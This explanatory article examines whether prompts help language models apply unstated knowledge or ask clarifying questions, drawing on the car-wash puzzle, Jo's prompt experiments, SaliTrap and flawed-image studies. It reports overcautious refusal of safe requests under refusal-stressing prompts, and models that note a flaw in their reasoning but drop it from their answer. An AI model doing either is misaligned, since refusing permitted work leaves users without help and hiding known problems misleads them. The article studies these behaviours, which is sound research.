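# Can prompts make language models use unstated knowledge or ask clarifying questions?

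## What a prompt can change, and how to tell whether it helped

A large language model is a computer program that takes in text and produces more text, a fragment at a time. Its output depends on its weights and its prompt. The weights are a very large set of numbers that the developer sets by training the program on a great deal of writing. The prompt is the text that the program receives on a particular occasion. An ordinary user can change the prompt but not the weights.

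Language models often answer as if a question contained everything relevant to it, so when someone asking for advice leaves out an important detail, the answer can be fluent but wrong. Many people respond by telling the model to consider what they haven't said, check for conditions they may have overlooked, or ask questions before answering. Researchers have tried such instructions on everyday advice, programming, medical consultations and other tasks. Whether these instructions help depends mostly on where the missing information is.

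### Weights and input

In a chat product, the user writes only part of the prompt. The company that runs the product puts its own text, the system prompt, before the conversation, and the user normally never sees it. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, says in its documentation page *System prompts* that the Claude apps use one at the start of every conversation to supply current information and encourage certain behaviours. Outside developers who build on a model can also add instructions. *Our approach to the Model Spec*, from ChatGPT's maker OpenAI, describes a chain of command that covers instructions from the company, developers and users. An instruction such as "ask before you answer" may therefore come from any of the three.

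A prompt can supply facts that a model's weights lack, but it does not change the weights. Willison (2026), in *Changes in the system prompt between Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7*, found that the older prompt stated who the current president of the United States was, because the model's training data ended too early to include this and the model would otherwise deny it. The newer prompt omits the statement, which Willison attributed to the newer model's later training data. The fact was now in the weights, so the prompt no longer had to supply it. Anthropic's *Prompt sistem Claude Opus 5* (2026) still supplies a fact that the weights lack. It describes a suspension of two other Claude models in June 2026 and adds that Claude knows of these events "only from this notice". Without the notice or a web search, the model would have no information about the suspension.

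Huang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching Language Models To Gather Information Proactively*, put the same point in symbols. Let E be the explicit information in a request, I the implicit information that a good answer also needs, and f_θ the model with weights θ. Then:

- the ideal answer is f_θ(E, I);
- the answer the user actually gets is f_θ(E);
- an answer that follows some inference or questioning is f_θ(E, Î), where Î is the model's best estimate of I.

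The θ is the same in all three lines. A prompt can only alter what stands inside the brackets. (Huang and colleagues went on to alter θ as well, by further training, but nobody can do that from a chat window.)

### Three situations that look alike

A model can give a confident answer that ignores something important for at least three different reasons, and the failure looks much the same in each case.

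**The model has the knowledge but does not apply it.** A host asks for a stir-fry recipe for a guest with coeliac disease, and the model includes ordinary soy sauce. If the host then asks whether the soy sauce contains wheat, the model correctly answers yes. The wheat is a hidden condition, an unstated fact that rules out the obvious answer. The best-known test question of this type is whether to walk or drive to a nearby car wash.

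**Only the user has the information.** Suppose a parent asks how much fever medicine to give a child but doesn't mention the child's weight. This request is underspecified, meaning it lacks information needed to determine the right answer. Even if the model learned every dosing chart in training, it didn't learn this child's weight, which the parent can supply in a few seconds.

**The knowledge is in neither the weights nor the input, and the user cannot supply it.** A new employee asks the model why the company's nightly backup skips a certain folder. An engineer excluded the folder years ago for a good reason but never wrote the reason down, so neither the model nor the employee has access to it.

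Asking the model directly for the missing fact, in a fresh conversation, separates many of these cases. A correct reply indicates that the model had the knowledge but did not apply it. An incorrect reply is harder to interpret, because a model can reproduce a fact in the wording it was trained on and still fail to recall it when the question is put differently. Real requests also mix these cases. The parent may have left out the weight and also overlooked that a second medicine in the cupboard contains the same ingredient. The model could have pointed out the shared ingredient unprompted.

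### Reminders, hints and instructions to ask

A *reminder prompt* is text added to a prompt that contains no facts about the task, such as "Consider unstated context." In *The Model Says Walk*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested a more specific one, which told the model to "list the necessary conditions that must be true" for the goal. That wording is still general enough to use for a recipe, a train journey or a tax return.

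A *hint* states the missing fact, as in "soy sauce contains wheat", or points to it, as in "check the sauces for gluten". If the answer improves after a hint, that is largely because the person who wrote the hint knew what was missing. A user who already knows that has little need of the advice. Hints are still useful in experiments for showing whether a model can act on a fact once it is given. In one scenario, Li and colleagues added the clause "the couch is far too heavy to carry". To test whether any extra clause would have the same effect, they also wrote a control version with an irrelevant clause of similar length, about the colour of the couch's cover. The irrelevant clauses changed almost nothing across their ten models, so any effect of the hints came from what they stated.

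The two are not always easy to tell apart. Li and colleagues also tried an instruction to imagine that the most prominent resource in the question was unavailable. It states no fact about any scenario, but its writer had to know what kind of information was missing from the questions.

Permission or an order to ask questions lets the model get new information from the user, though the instruction itself adds no facts and need not prompt any reflection. It can be unconditional ("always ask one question first") or tied to a condition. For example, Anthropic's system prompt tells Claude to ask for a child's age and weight if a request about children's over-the-counter medicine gives neither. In ordinary conversation, the same prompt steers Claude towards attempting even an ambiguous query before asking for clarification. The version that Willison examined reserved questions at the outset for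 requests that are "genuinely unanswerable without the missing information". Each of these instructions affects how readily the model asks, and a different product could use different ones with the same weights.

So no single instruction suits all three situations. A reminder may well be enough for the soy sauce, where asking the host is unnecessary and may not help, since the host may not know that it contains wheat. With the medicine, a reminder can at best produce a cautious answer or a list of doses by weight until the parent supplies the child's weight. With the backup folder, the model can admit that it doesn't know the engineer's reason or suggest whom to ask, but better wording won't recover that reason. Somebody has to get it from the engineer or a record and add it to the input.

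### Counting both kinds of error

Suppose a researcher collects a hundred underspecified requests, adds "always ask a clarifying question first" to the prompt, and counts how many replies contain a clarifying question. The score will be close to 100%, but a program that printed "Could you tell me more?" in reply to everything would score 100%. Similarly, if the cautious answer is correct on every item in a test, a model can get full marks by favouring caution, regardless of what the items contain.

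The remedy is to include matched cases that do not call for the behaviour. For questions this means complete requests alongside incomplete ones, and there are then two ways to go wrong. The *missed-question rate* is the share of incomplete requests on which the model fails to ask. The *needless-question rate* is the share of complete requests on which it asks anyway. *Selectivity* combines them:

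S = p(behaviour when needed) − p(behaviour when not needed)

A model that asks exactly when it should has S = 1. A model that always asks has S = 0, and so does one that never asks. If the test contains equal numbers of complete and incomplete requests, accuracy follows directly from the two error rates:

accuracy = 1 − (missed-question rate + needless-question rate) / 2 = (1 + S) / 2

Li and colleagues use the same two formulas for hidden conditions, where the behaviour in question is choosing the more demanding option.

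An invented example shows what this catches. A developer adds a prompt that encourages questions, and the model's behaviour changes as follows.

| | Without the prompt | With the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Asks on incomplete requests | 20% | 90% |
| Asks on complete requests | 10% | 80% |
| Missed-question rate | 80% | 10% |
| Needless-question rate | 10% | 80% |
| Selectivity S | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Accuracy on a balanced test | 55% | 55% |

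The prompt raises accuracy on incomplete requests from 20% to 90%, but the model distinguishes them from complete requests no better than before. It misses fewer necessary questions and asks more unnecessary ones. The measured effect therefore depends on the mix of requests in the test. With the same model and prompt, overall accuracy rises from 34% to 76% if four in five requests are incomplete, but falls from 76% to 34% if four in five are complete.

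Signal detection theory, which psychologists developed to study human observers, gives a more exact account of this exchange. Imagine that each request produces some amount of evidence that information is missing, and that the model asks when the evidence passes a threshold. *Sensitivity*, written d′, is the distance between the typical evidence for incomplete requests and for complete ones, in units of their spread. The *criterion*, c, is the position of the threshold. With H for the rate of asking when needed, F for the rate when not needed, and z for the function that converts a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve:

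d′ = z(H) − z(F)  and  c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

In the invented example, d′ stays at 0.44, while the criterion moves from +1.06, a strong bias against asking, to −1.06, a strong bias toward asking.

S can also rise when the threshold moves, even if the model gets no better at telling incomplete requests from complete ones. If the prompt had moved the threshold only to the midpoint, the model would have asked on about 59% of incomplete requests and 41% of complete ones. S would have risen from 0.10 to about 0.17, with d′ still at 0.44. A modest gain in S therefore doesn't by itself show that the model has become better at noticing what is missing, though users still benefit from a better-placed threshold because they get fewer errors in total.

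This pattern is common in real systems. *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) describes two small models with balanced accuracies of 0.65 and 0.64 on a benchmark that tests when to call an external tool. One rarely calls the tool even when it should, and the other calls it on most examples, including many where it should not. Accuracy alone doesn't show that the first model should call the tool more often and the second less often.

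*System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety* (Gupta and Tanwisuth, 2026) measured how often 13 models refused the same safe and unsafe requests under eight families of system prompt. The choice of prompt family accounted for about 29% of the variation in criterion (how readily a model refuses) that other factors left unexplained, and about 8% of the corresponding variation in sensitivity (how well it distinguishes unsafe requests from safe ones). All 13 models refused more readily under prompts that stressed refusal than under prompts that stressed answering. More explicit prompts made models readier to refuse without reliably improving sensitivity. Prompts to clarify ambiguous requests produced slightly lower sensitivity than prompts to answer directly (2.28 against 2.46). This result calls for caution because the analysis counted every response other than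 a refusal as a failure to refuse, even a sensible question about a harmful request. The three most advanced models were also tested on only 28 to 30 requests each, so the evidence is stronger for the other ten, whose weights are publicly available.

Refusing is different from asking, so the percentages should not be applied to asking, but the general tendency recurs elsewhere. In *Represented but misread* (2026), attempts to bias models' judgments mainly shifted the criterion and left sensitivity roughly unchanged. The paper treats the criterion as a property of the model together with its prompt. Training can have the same effect. *AgentAbstain* (2026) compares two generations of DeepSeek models on tasks where an agent should sometimes decline to act. The newer generation was less likely to decline (c rose from 0.49 to 0.76), while its sensitivity barely changed (1.27 to 1.32).

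A prompt that only shifts the model's threshold for asking can still be useful. Balanced accuracy and S weight missed and needless questions equally, but one is often worse than the other. A needless question about a child's weight takes the parent a few seconds to answer, while a missed one could harm the child. In a system that handles thousands of routine, complete requests a day, needless questions may be the bigger problem. Developers should know whether a prompt trades missed questions for needless ones or the reverse, and should check for damage on tasks the prompt was not meant to affect. Commey (2026), in *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt*, added generic rules to the prompts of two older small models. In the worst case, passes on a task that required answers with citations fell from 26 of 30 to 9 of 30. Stricter instructions about output format improved both models' results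 on a data-extraction task. The test is tiny, but developers can easily repeat it on their own systems.

### Judge models and simulated users

Experimenters need a way to mark free-text answers and to reply to clarifying questions. People can do both, but they are slow and expensive, so many experiments use language models for one or both jobs.

A *judge model* grades another model's answers. Huang and colleagues, for example, break each writing task into a checklist, and a judge model decides whether the answer covers each item. The score is the fraction of items covered. Its accuracy depends on how well the judge grades, and raw agreement with human graders can overstate this because some agreement happens by chance. *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) tested 21 judge models over about 541,000 judgments. On one widely used set of chatbot answers, raw agreement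 with human preferences exceeded chance-corrected agreement by 33 to 41 percentage points. A judge that agreed with people 85% of the time scored only about 0.48 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

Consistent judges can also be biased. Two of the judges gave nearly the same verdicts on every rerun but favoured answers because of their position on the page. One chose the same position in about 69% of comparisons, even though each pair appeared in both orders.

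A reminder prompt tends to produce longer answers, so it will appear to work if the judge gives longer answers higher scores. Norman and colleagues found almost no preference for length under their single set of grading instructions. *Judging the Judges* (2026) reports that most of five judges preferred longer answers and one preferred shorter ones. *MM-JudgeBias* (2026) found preferences for length, for position and for the judge's own outputs in recent models that grade answers about images. Length bias seems to depend on the judge and its instructions, so an experimenter has to check for it each time.

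The most damaging error for this subject comes from the grading instructions. Li and colleagues gave a judge the hidden condition along with each answer. On the matched versions where the condition no longer applied, the judge marked 95 of 96 correct answers as wrong. When the same judge received only the question, the correct answer and the response, it agreed with a mechanical reading of all 480 answers. Researchers using the first set of instructions would have concluded that the models were over-applying the condition, when in fact the judge was.

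Huang and colleagues took writing tasks from professionals and hid the recommended procedure and output requirements from the tested model. It could ask up to five questions before its final draft, and a *simulated user*, a second model that had the full information, answered them. On social science tasks, the average score of GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, rose from 0.46 when it drafted straight away to 0.56 when it could ask questions. On humanities tasks, it rose from 0.40 to 0.57. This is good evidence that questions can bring in information that the weights do not hold. But every task had something hidden, so the test doesn't measure how often a model asks needless questions.

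Simulated users also differ from people. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compared 451 people with 31 simulators playing the customer in the same 165 airline and retail tasks, with the same customer-service agent. The agent succeeded 63.6% of the time with people and up to 77.8% with simulators. A typical simulator opened with a full name, an email address and an order number, while a real customer would mention a return and a first name. *TRACER* (2026) likewise describes real users in customer-service dialogues as terse and says they give information bit by bit, while simulators tend to supply too much and cooperate too readily.

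A simulated user can distort results on clarifying questions in both directions. If it provides every fact at the start, there is little left to ask about, and a model that never asks will look better than it is. If it reveals facts only when asked, but always answers fully and correctly, questions will look more productive than they would be with a person who may have forgotten the order number. It also answers a fifth question as readily as the first, so the results won't reflect the burden of needless questions unless the experimenter counts them separately.

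*SimulatorArena* (2025), by contrast, concludes that simulators can be an effective, low-cost substitute for people. Zhou and colleagues still recommend using simulators for broad comparisons, then having people complete a smaller set of easier and harder tasks from each domain and reporting whether the ranking of the systems stays the same.

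## The car-wash question and the prompts that seemed to fix it

In mid-February 2026, a Mastodon user called Kevin asked four AI assistants, "I want to wash my car. The car wash is 50 meters away ..." Perplexity, ChatGPT, Claude and Mistral all recommended walking, which would leave the car at home. Kevin's post about the answers then drew 943 comments on the technology forum Hacker News, according to *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality* (Jo, 2026).

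People soon pasted the question into chatbots and shared screenshots of the wrong answers. In *About the AI Roundtable*, Wunderlich objects that these were one-off trials, that users' saved memories and settings may have affected the answers, and that different people got different results. Wunderlich works at Opper, whose software gives developers access to many models through one connection, and used that software to run a larger test.

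### Fifty-three models and 10,000 people

Wunderlich's *Car Wash Test on 53 leading AI models* gave each model the question without a system prompt and required it to choose "drive" or "walk" and give a reason. On a single run, 11 of the 53 correctly chose to drive. Wunderlich then asked every model ten more times. Five chose to drive all ten times, 33 never did, and the other 15 varied. GPT-5, for example, chose to drive seven times.

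The five reliable models were Claude Opus 4.6, Grok-4, Gemini 3 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite. Flash Lite is a small, older model, and the later Gemini 2.5 Pro passed only four of its ten runs, so success didn't simply follow general ability. A model could also answer "drive" without taking the hidden condition into account. Perplexity's Sonar did so in the single run, on the grounds that walking burns calories and that producing the food to replace them pollutes more than a 50-metre drive. In the next ten runs it gave the same argument but answered "walk" every time.

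Many people had replied to the screenshots that humans would fail too, so Rapidata, a company that collects human judgments, asked 10,000 people the same question with the same two options. Of these, 71.5% chose to drive. Seven of the 53 models did better than that over ten runs.

### Is it a fair question?

People seldom ask a question whose answer is obvious, so a listener may look for some other meaning. Perhaps the car is already at the car wash, or the speaker only wants to buy shampoo there and wash the car at home. If so, the request is underspecified, and the best reply might be a question. IBM's *The viral "car wash" LLM challenge doesn't mean what you think* reports that some people blamed the testers for leaving out information, while others thought the model should have asked for it. Chris Hay, a scientist at IBM, said of the second idea, "That would get annoying really quickly."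 Opper's test required both the models and the people to choose an answer, so neither could ask for more information.

The human results give this objection some support, since about 2,850 people chose to walk, so the answer is less automatic than the jokes implied. But we can't tell from their answers whether they had a different meaning in mind or just answered too quickly. Most people settled on the ordinary reading, and a model meant to be useful should normally do the same.

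Models that recommended walking usually argued that 50 metres is a short distance and that walking saves fuel, without mentioning another reading of the question. Claude Opus 4.5 advised walking to the car wash and then driving the car through it, which makes sense only if the car is already there. Claude Sonnet 4.5 mentioned that an automatic wash might require driving the car in, but still recommended walking.

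Clearer wording doesn't always help either. *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?* (Wu, Xue and colleagues, 2026) shows Gemini and DeepSeek recommending a walk to a user who wants to "get my car washed" 50 metres from home. In one of Jo's experiments, the prompt stated that the car was parked in the user's driveway, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 still failed to recommend driving in 14 of 20 runs. Ambiguity can't explain these wrong answers, though it may explain some others.

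### Adding one part of a prompt at a time

Jo develops InterviewMate, an application that suggests answers to people during live job interviews. It had answered "drive" when other assistants said "walk", and Jo wanted to know which part of its system prompt was responsible. The experiment used Claude Sonnet 4.5, a distance of 100 metres and four possible additions to the prompt:

- a role, which cast the model as an expert adviser;
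- STAR, a template that job candidates use to structure their answers;
- a profile of a user called Sarah, who is at home with her 2022 Honda Civic parked in the driveway;
- simulated retrieved notes, such as one saying that the car needs a wash after a road trip.

The STAR prompt is an instruction to work through the situation, the task to be accomplished, the action that would accomplish it, and the result of that action, in that order. It doesn't mention cars, so it is a reminder prompt. The profile is closer to a hint because it includes the car's location, but the model still has to work out that the car needs to be somewhere else.

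| System prompt | Recommended driving |
|---|---|
| None | 0 of 20 |
| Role | 0 of 20 |
| Role and profile | 6 of 20 |
| Role and STAR | 17 of 20 |
| Role, STAR and profile | 19 of 20 |
| Role, STAR, profile and retrieved notes | 20 of 20 |

The STAR reminder did much better than the facts in the profile, with 17 correct answers against 6. If the two were equally effective, a gap that large would turn up only about once in a thousand such experiments. In the last two rows, the profile added two correct answers and the notes added one. Chance could easily produce differences that small, so they are weak evidence for Jo's conclusion that both are necessary for perfect reliability. With 20 runs, STAR's 85% is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 62% to 97%.

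Jo attributes the improvement to the task step. Each piece of a language model's answer depends on the text before it. "Drive" follows naturally if the model has just written that the task is to get the car to the car wash, but walking is still a sensible option if it has written that the task is to get yourself there efficiently. In all 17 successful runs with the role and STAR, the task line was mainly about the car, and in the three failures it was about the person.

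That fits the explanation but doesn't establish it. The model wrote both the task line and the recommendation, so whatever inclined it towards driving may have shaped both. A stronger test would supply the task line, sometimes about the car and sometimes about the person, and see whether the recommendation changed. Jo also didn't try a plain instruction to think step by step. Without that comparison, we can't separate the benefit of stating the goal from the benefit of writing almost anything relevant before answering. The role made replies slower and longer without improving them, but this doesn't rule out the second benefit, because extra text can influence a recommendation only if it comes first.

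After each failure, Jo asked, "How will I get my car washed if I am walking?" With no system prompt, the model corrected itself in 19 of 20 cases. So it could use the relevant knowledge, although the follow-up question nearly states the answer. Jo suggests that a wrong answer is harder to correct once the model has built a structured argument for it. The evidence is four failures under the STAR prompts, and the model corrected two of them.

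Jo used a program to mark the answers. Its first version looked for the words "walk" and "drive" and classed every reply that discussed both as ambiguous, so every prompt scored zero. The final version looked for 14 patterns for recommendations to drive and 9 for recommendations to walk. If a reply matched both kinds, the program chose one only if its matches outnumbered the other's by two to one.

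### The same template inside a real product

The prompts in that experiment were much shorter than InterviewMate's own. About ten days later, *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* (Jo, 2026) reported what happened when STAR was one part of the product's prompt of more than 60 lines. This time the model was Claude Sonnet 4.6. Jo tested the long prompt with two user profiles, one for a candidate applying to Anthropic and one for a candidate applying to OpenAI, and compared both versions with the original prompt of about ten lines. The marking program now also checked whether a reply mentioned anywhere that the car had to be at the car wash.

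| Prompt | Recommended driving | Mentioned the condition | Did both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short prompt with STAR | 20 of 20 | 20 of 20 | 20 of 20 |
| Product prompt, OpenAI candidate | 6 of 20 | 7 of 20 | 2 of 20 |
| Product prompt, Anthropic candidate | 0 of 20 | 0 of 20 | 0 of 20 |

Jo then ran the short prompt another 100 times and got 100 correct answers. However, neither experiment included a run of Sonnet 4.6 without STAR, so it is unclear how much of the perfect score came from the template and how much from the newer model.

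Jo offers two explanations for the collapse. The first is that dozens of other instructions weakened STAR's effect, as did its position in the middle of the prompt, where text tends to influence models less. The second, which Jo considers the specific mechanism, is that instructions such as "Lead with specifics" made the model state its conclusion before it reasoned. One reply began with "Short answer: Walk." The model then went through the STAR steps, noted that the car had to be at the car wash, and ended by telling the user to drive.

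That reply came from a separate manual test with a different profile, and the main results contain few like it. If the model usually chose an answer too early and then reasoned well, many of the wrong answers should mention the condition. None of the Anthropic candidate's did, while five of the OpenAI candidate's replies mentioned it without clearly recommending driving. So at most 5 of the 34 failures resemble that reply, and the program found no mention of the condition in the other 29.

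Prompt length can't be the whole explanation either, since both candidates had the same instructions but scored 0 and 6. The product prompt, printed in Jo's appendix, contains several other possible causes. It sets a target of 30 to 60 words for most answers, which leaves little room for four steps of reasoning. It also casts the model as a job candidate and presents the user's input as an interview question. The words "Lead with specifics" are followed by "not generalities", so the instruction reads more like a request for detail than an order to put the conclusion first.

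Removing these instructions one at a time would show which matter. Jo suggests testing prompts of intermediate length and moving STAR to other positions, but tried neither. Whatever the cause, a developer who finds a useful instruction in a short test prompt needs to test it again in the prompt that customers will use.

Jo was also testing Jo's own product, InterviewMate, and so had an interest in showing that the first paper's prompt worked. In the follow-up, Jo acknowledges this and withdraws the suggestion that the first results validated InterviewMate's design. The follow-up concludes that the original "drive" answer, which Jo could not reproduce, was probably a quirk of one user profile.

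Both papers use one question and two models from one company, and in every run the right answer was to drive. Neither includes a matched question where the right answer is to walk, such as one about a coffee shop 100 metres away, so selectivity can't be calculated. Opper's *I want to wash my car* poll shows why such a question is needed. In a version that put the car wash 8,500 metres away, 44 of 46 models chose to drive, but some explained only that it was too far to walk.

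### Impossible errands

Wu and colleagues looked for the same kind of failure in a much larger set of questions. They call it *salience bias*, a model's tendency to work on prominent details, especially numbers, while overlooking something the task depends on. Their benchmark, SaliTrap, has 1,145 questions, each built around something impossible. In one, the user asks how many trips a worker will need to carry 300 kilograms of sand using an open funnel. In another, a shopper plans to pay a supermarket with amusement-park tokens and asks how much change to expect. The model passes if it identifies the problem, explains it correctly and doesn't carry out the calculation.

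The best of 12 models, Claude Opus 4.7, passed 54.8% of the questions. Eight models passed fewer than 30%, and the lowest score was 8.8%. These figures don't estimate how often models make such mistakes in ordinary use, because Wu and colleagues rewrote questions that a model handled too easily and kept the ones that caused failures. They screened the questions this way against four of the 12 models, including Claude Opus 4.7.

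The models failed in different ways. DeepSeek-V4-Flash raised no objection on about 60% of the questions. GLM-5.1 raised none on only 29%, but on another 44% it recognised the problem and did the task anyway. Some of those answers may be less bad than they sound, because a reply that warned the shopper about the tokens and then did the sum would still count as a failure.

Wu and colleagues argue that the models have the relevant knowledge but fail to apply it. For four models, they took the questions on which the model had recognised the problem but complied anyway, and asked about the impossible premise on its own, without the errand or the numbers. The models then judged it correctly in 90% to 97% of cases. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because the models' original answers had already shown that they knew about the problem. This part of the study left out the more interesting cases,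 in which a model never objected.

In the prompt experiment, Wu and colleagues put three instructions in front of all 1,145 questions, using two of the weaker models. None of the instructions contained facts about any specific errand.

| Instruction | GLM-5.1: passed | GLM-5.1: no objection | DeepSeek-V4-Pro: passed | DeepSeek-V4-Pro: no objection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25.9% | 27.1% | 13.4% | 43.0% |
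| First check whether the tools, materials and conditions are adequate, and stop if not | 57.4% | 0.4% | 42.5% | 5.0% |
| First write a one-sentence verdict on whether the task is feasible, and stop if not | 43.8% | 0.2% | 32.1% | 1.2% |
| Warning that the question may contain an impossible premise | 47.8% | 5.1% | 34.7% | 12.2% |

All three instructions raised the pass rate by at least about 18 percentage points, and the open-ended check raised it by about 30. A pass requires a correct explanation, so a model couldn't raise its pass rate by refusing everything. The instructions evidently brought out knowledge that the models had not been using.

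The instructions were better at getting the model to object than at changing what it did next. When GLM-5.1 had to write a verdict first, it almost always objected, yet its answers to 56% of the questions still didn't pass. Wu and colleagues suspect that the rigid format sometimes produced a perfunctory verdict that had no effect on the rest of the answer. Two of the instructions also told the model to stop if the task was impossible, which the marking scheme rewards, so some of the improvement may come from stopping rather than from noticing more problems.

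But SaliTrap has the same gap as Jo's experiments, because every question in it contains an impossible premise. A model warned about impossible premises might also find them in reasonable requests, and refuse to plan a delivery because the van could break down. Measuring how often that happens would require feasible errands of the same style and length.

### Later models

The question has been shared so widely that newer models may have been trained on it. Marina Danilevsky, another scientist at IBM, said it no longer works as a test because it is on Reddit: "It's been learned." Opper's later polls don't support this. In one, 37 of 50 models still chose to walk.

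Results from smaller polls that took one answer from each model varied from poll to poll. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 both chose driving in one Opper poll, but GPT-5.5 chose walking in another. Claude Fable 5 chose walking when Opper used the original wording, but chose driving on a reworded version and called the puzzle "a classic trick question".

The newest models named in these polls, Claude Fable 5 and Grok 4.5, are older than the leading models of autumn 2026, so the results may not apply to those newer models. Even a perfect score from a newer model would be hard to interpret, because the model might have memorized the answer to a famous puzzle. An unfamiliar errand with the same kind of unstated condition would be a better test.

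## Requiring a clarifying question every time: gains and costs

Opper's car-wash test allowed only two answers, so no model could ask where the car was. *Hidden in Plain Sight* (Yan, Li and colleagues, 2025) instead required models to ask a question before doing anything else. Two OpenAI models, o3 and GPT-4o, had overlooked about two thirds of the problems in a set of flawed requests, but they scored about 95% when they had to ask a question first.

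### Requests that don't fit the picture

The models in this study were multimodal, meaning that they accept images as well as text. Each of about 650 requests came with an image that made it impossible or unwise to do as the user asked, though nothing in the wording gave this away. The flaws were of four kinds:

- a missing object, such as a frying pan that isn't on the stove;
- several candidates, as when the user says "Turn off the computer and store it away" and there are several on the desk;
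- a contradiction, as when the user asks for a lipstick's brand and the web page gives two different ones;
- an impossible task, such as moving a sofa through a doorway that is too narrow.

A judge model marked the replies. A reply passed if it pointed out the problem or asked about it. If several objects fitted the request, a reply that covered all of them also passed.

| What the model received | o3 | GPT-4o |
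|---|---|---|
| The request alone | 31.5% | 35.4% |
| A cautious persona | 46.3% | 50.6% |
| Permission to ask a question instead of answering | 32.8% | 58.2% |
| An order to ask a question first | 94.6% | 96.3% |
| A direct yes-or-no question about the flaw | 83.5% | 65.1% |

The persona, a reminder prompt, described a careful assistant that puts accuracy and safety first, even if this means questioning the request. Both models gained about 15 percentage points, but unevenly across tasks. GPT-4o improved by 37 points on impossible tasks but got about 7 points worse when several objects fitted the request.

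Allowing o3 to ask clarifying questions barely helped it. It asked them on only 13.8% of the requests, though nearly all of its questions were relevant. It answered the rest directly, and only 22% of those answers mentioned the flaw. GPT-4o asked about half the time and improved much more. So o3 could ask good questions but seldom did unless required to.

The other four models, which were much smaller, passed 7% to 22% of the requests unprompted and 47% to 67% when they had to ask. Permission to ask helped three of them, but the fourth, Phi-3.5-Vision, fell from 16.7% to 11.5%. The paper lists this drop as a gain, apparently because it subtracts another model's starting score.

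### Did the models notice the flaws and keep quiet?

Yan and colleagues conclude that the stronger models often recognise a problem but suppress it to comply with the user. They base this mainly on the models' answers to direct questions about the flaws and on a comparison of the models' reasoning with their final answers.

The direct questions gave the model a hint by telling it what kind of flaw to look for. The correct answer was also the same throughout each category. It was always "no" when the question was whether an object was present, so a model that habitually said "no" would seem perceptive. Qwen2.5-VL, one of the small models, answered correctly for 96% of the missing objects but 3% of the contradictions, where the answer was always "yes".

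o3 did well on both sorts of question, so it could evidently detect most of the flaws once it knew what to look for. The case for GPT-4o is weaker. Asked directly whether a page contained an inconsistency, it said yes only 29% of the time, slightly less often than it had pointed one out unprompted. Contradictions made up about two fifths of the test.

To compare reasoning with answers, the researchers told each model to think step by step, with its thoughts in one labelled section and its final answer in another, and graded the two sections separately. GPT-4o mentioned the flaw in 40.9% of its reasoning sections but only 17.7% of its answers. For o3, the figures were 28.0% and 13.5%. The four small models showed almost no gap.

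o3's gap came almost entirely from contradictions, which it mentioned in 41% of its reasoning sections and 6% of its answers. On the other three kinds of flaw, the two scores were nearly equal. The format may explain some of this. If a model has been told to keep its thoughts separate from its answer, it may note in the first section that the page gives two brands and then put one brand in the second. A user who read the whole reply would still see the warning.

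The same instruction also roughly halved the two models' answer scores compared with no instruction. So the experiment measured the gap under a prompt that made the answers worse. Yan and colleagues suspect that training models to be compliant is the underlying cause, but they didn't compare models with and without such training.

Tests of newer models provide better evidence. *MMPCBench* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 multimodal models on 3,146 flawed inputs, mostly adapted from academic questions, without telling the models to look for problems. On average, they flagged 33% of the flaws. GPT-5.2 flagged 28% and Claude Sonnet 4.5 40%.

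Five of the models produced readable thinking before they answered, so the researchers didn't have to request a separate section for it. In their thinking, these models identified an average of 47% of the flaws, compared with 28% in their answers. On average, 46% of the flaws that a model identified in its thinking were missing from its answer. This share ranged from 28% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 68% for Doubao-Seed-1.6-vision. In a smaller test on 120 inputs, raising the thinking effort setting reduced it from 27% to 19% for Claude.

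So models do sometimes leave out a problem they have already identified, but this accounts for only about a fifth of the flaws in the test. "Suppression" is also a strong word for these omissions, since a model might drop a point because it treats it as minor or has already settled on an interpretation. More than half of the flaws never appeared in the thinking at all. For those, a prompt would have to make the model search harder for flaws, and encouraging it to mention what it finds wouldn't be enough.

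### What a score of 95% leaves out

In the flawed-image study, as in SaliTrap, every request contained a flaw, so the results give no needless-question rate.

A model ordered to ask a clarifying question can also reasonably infer that something needs clarifying, even though the order contains no facts about the image. The same order provides no such clue when an ordinary user adds it to every message, because most of those messages may be complete.

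When the prompt required a clarifying question, the researchers graded only the question. Nobody answered it, so a pass didn't mean that the model had finished the task, and we don't know whether it would have used an answer correctly.

The marking is also open to doubt, because the judge model read the request and the question but never saw the image. GPT-4o failed on fewer than 4% of the requests when it had to ask. Even if all of those failures involved contradictions, the judge must have passed its questions on about nine in ten of the contradictory pages. Yet GPT-4o had denied any inconsistency on 71% of the same pages. Perhaps the instruction to ask made it read them more carefully. But the judge could also have passed routine questions, such as whether the user wants the brand in the title, because it couldn't check what GPT-4o had seen.

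In *Don't Guess, Ask Wisely*, Zhang, Bao and colleagues (2026) ran the missing comparison on a different set of requests. They took 250 complete requests that people had sent to a commercial assistant and made two vaguer versions of each. In their example, the complete request is to summarise an article in five bullet points about its economic implications. The first vaguer version keeps the details but replaces "summarise" with "work on". The second is just "Help me work on this article". They then gave one model, Qwen3.5-27B, a system prompt that encouraged it to ask questions.

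| Type of request | Asked without the prompt | Asked with the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Goal unclear | 1.6% | 38.4% |
| Goal unclear and details missing | 2.0% | 47.2% |
| Complete | 1.6% | 42.8% |

The average for the two vague versions was 42.8%, the same as for the complete requests. The prompt made the model ask far more often, but no more selectively. The invented example earlier shows the same pattern, except that here the selectivity is zero.

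The questions helped on the vaguest requests, where a score for how well the final answer covered what the user wanted rose from 0.38 to 0.50 out of 1. The model could also learn to ask selectively, although this prompt didn't make it do so. After Zhang and colleagues trained the same model with rewards for questions that drew out useful information, it asked on about 90% of vague requests and 5% of complete ones.

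That result comes from one prompt and one model, and the prompt encouraged questions without requiring them. A strict requirement would be no more selective. But leaving models to their defaults doesn't solve the problem, because without such a prompt GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each asked questions on fewer than 11% of the vague requests.

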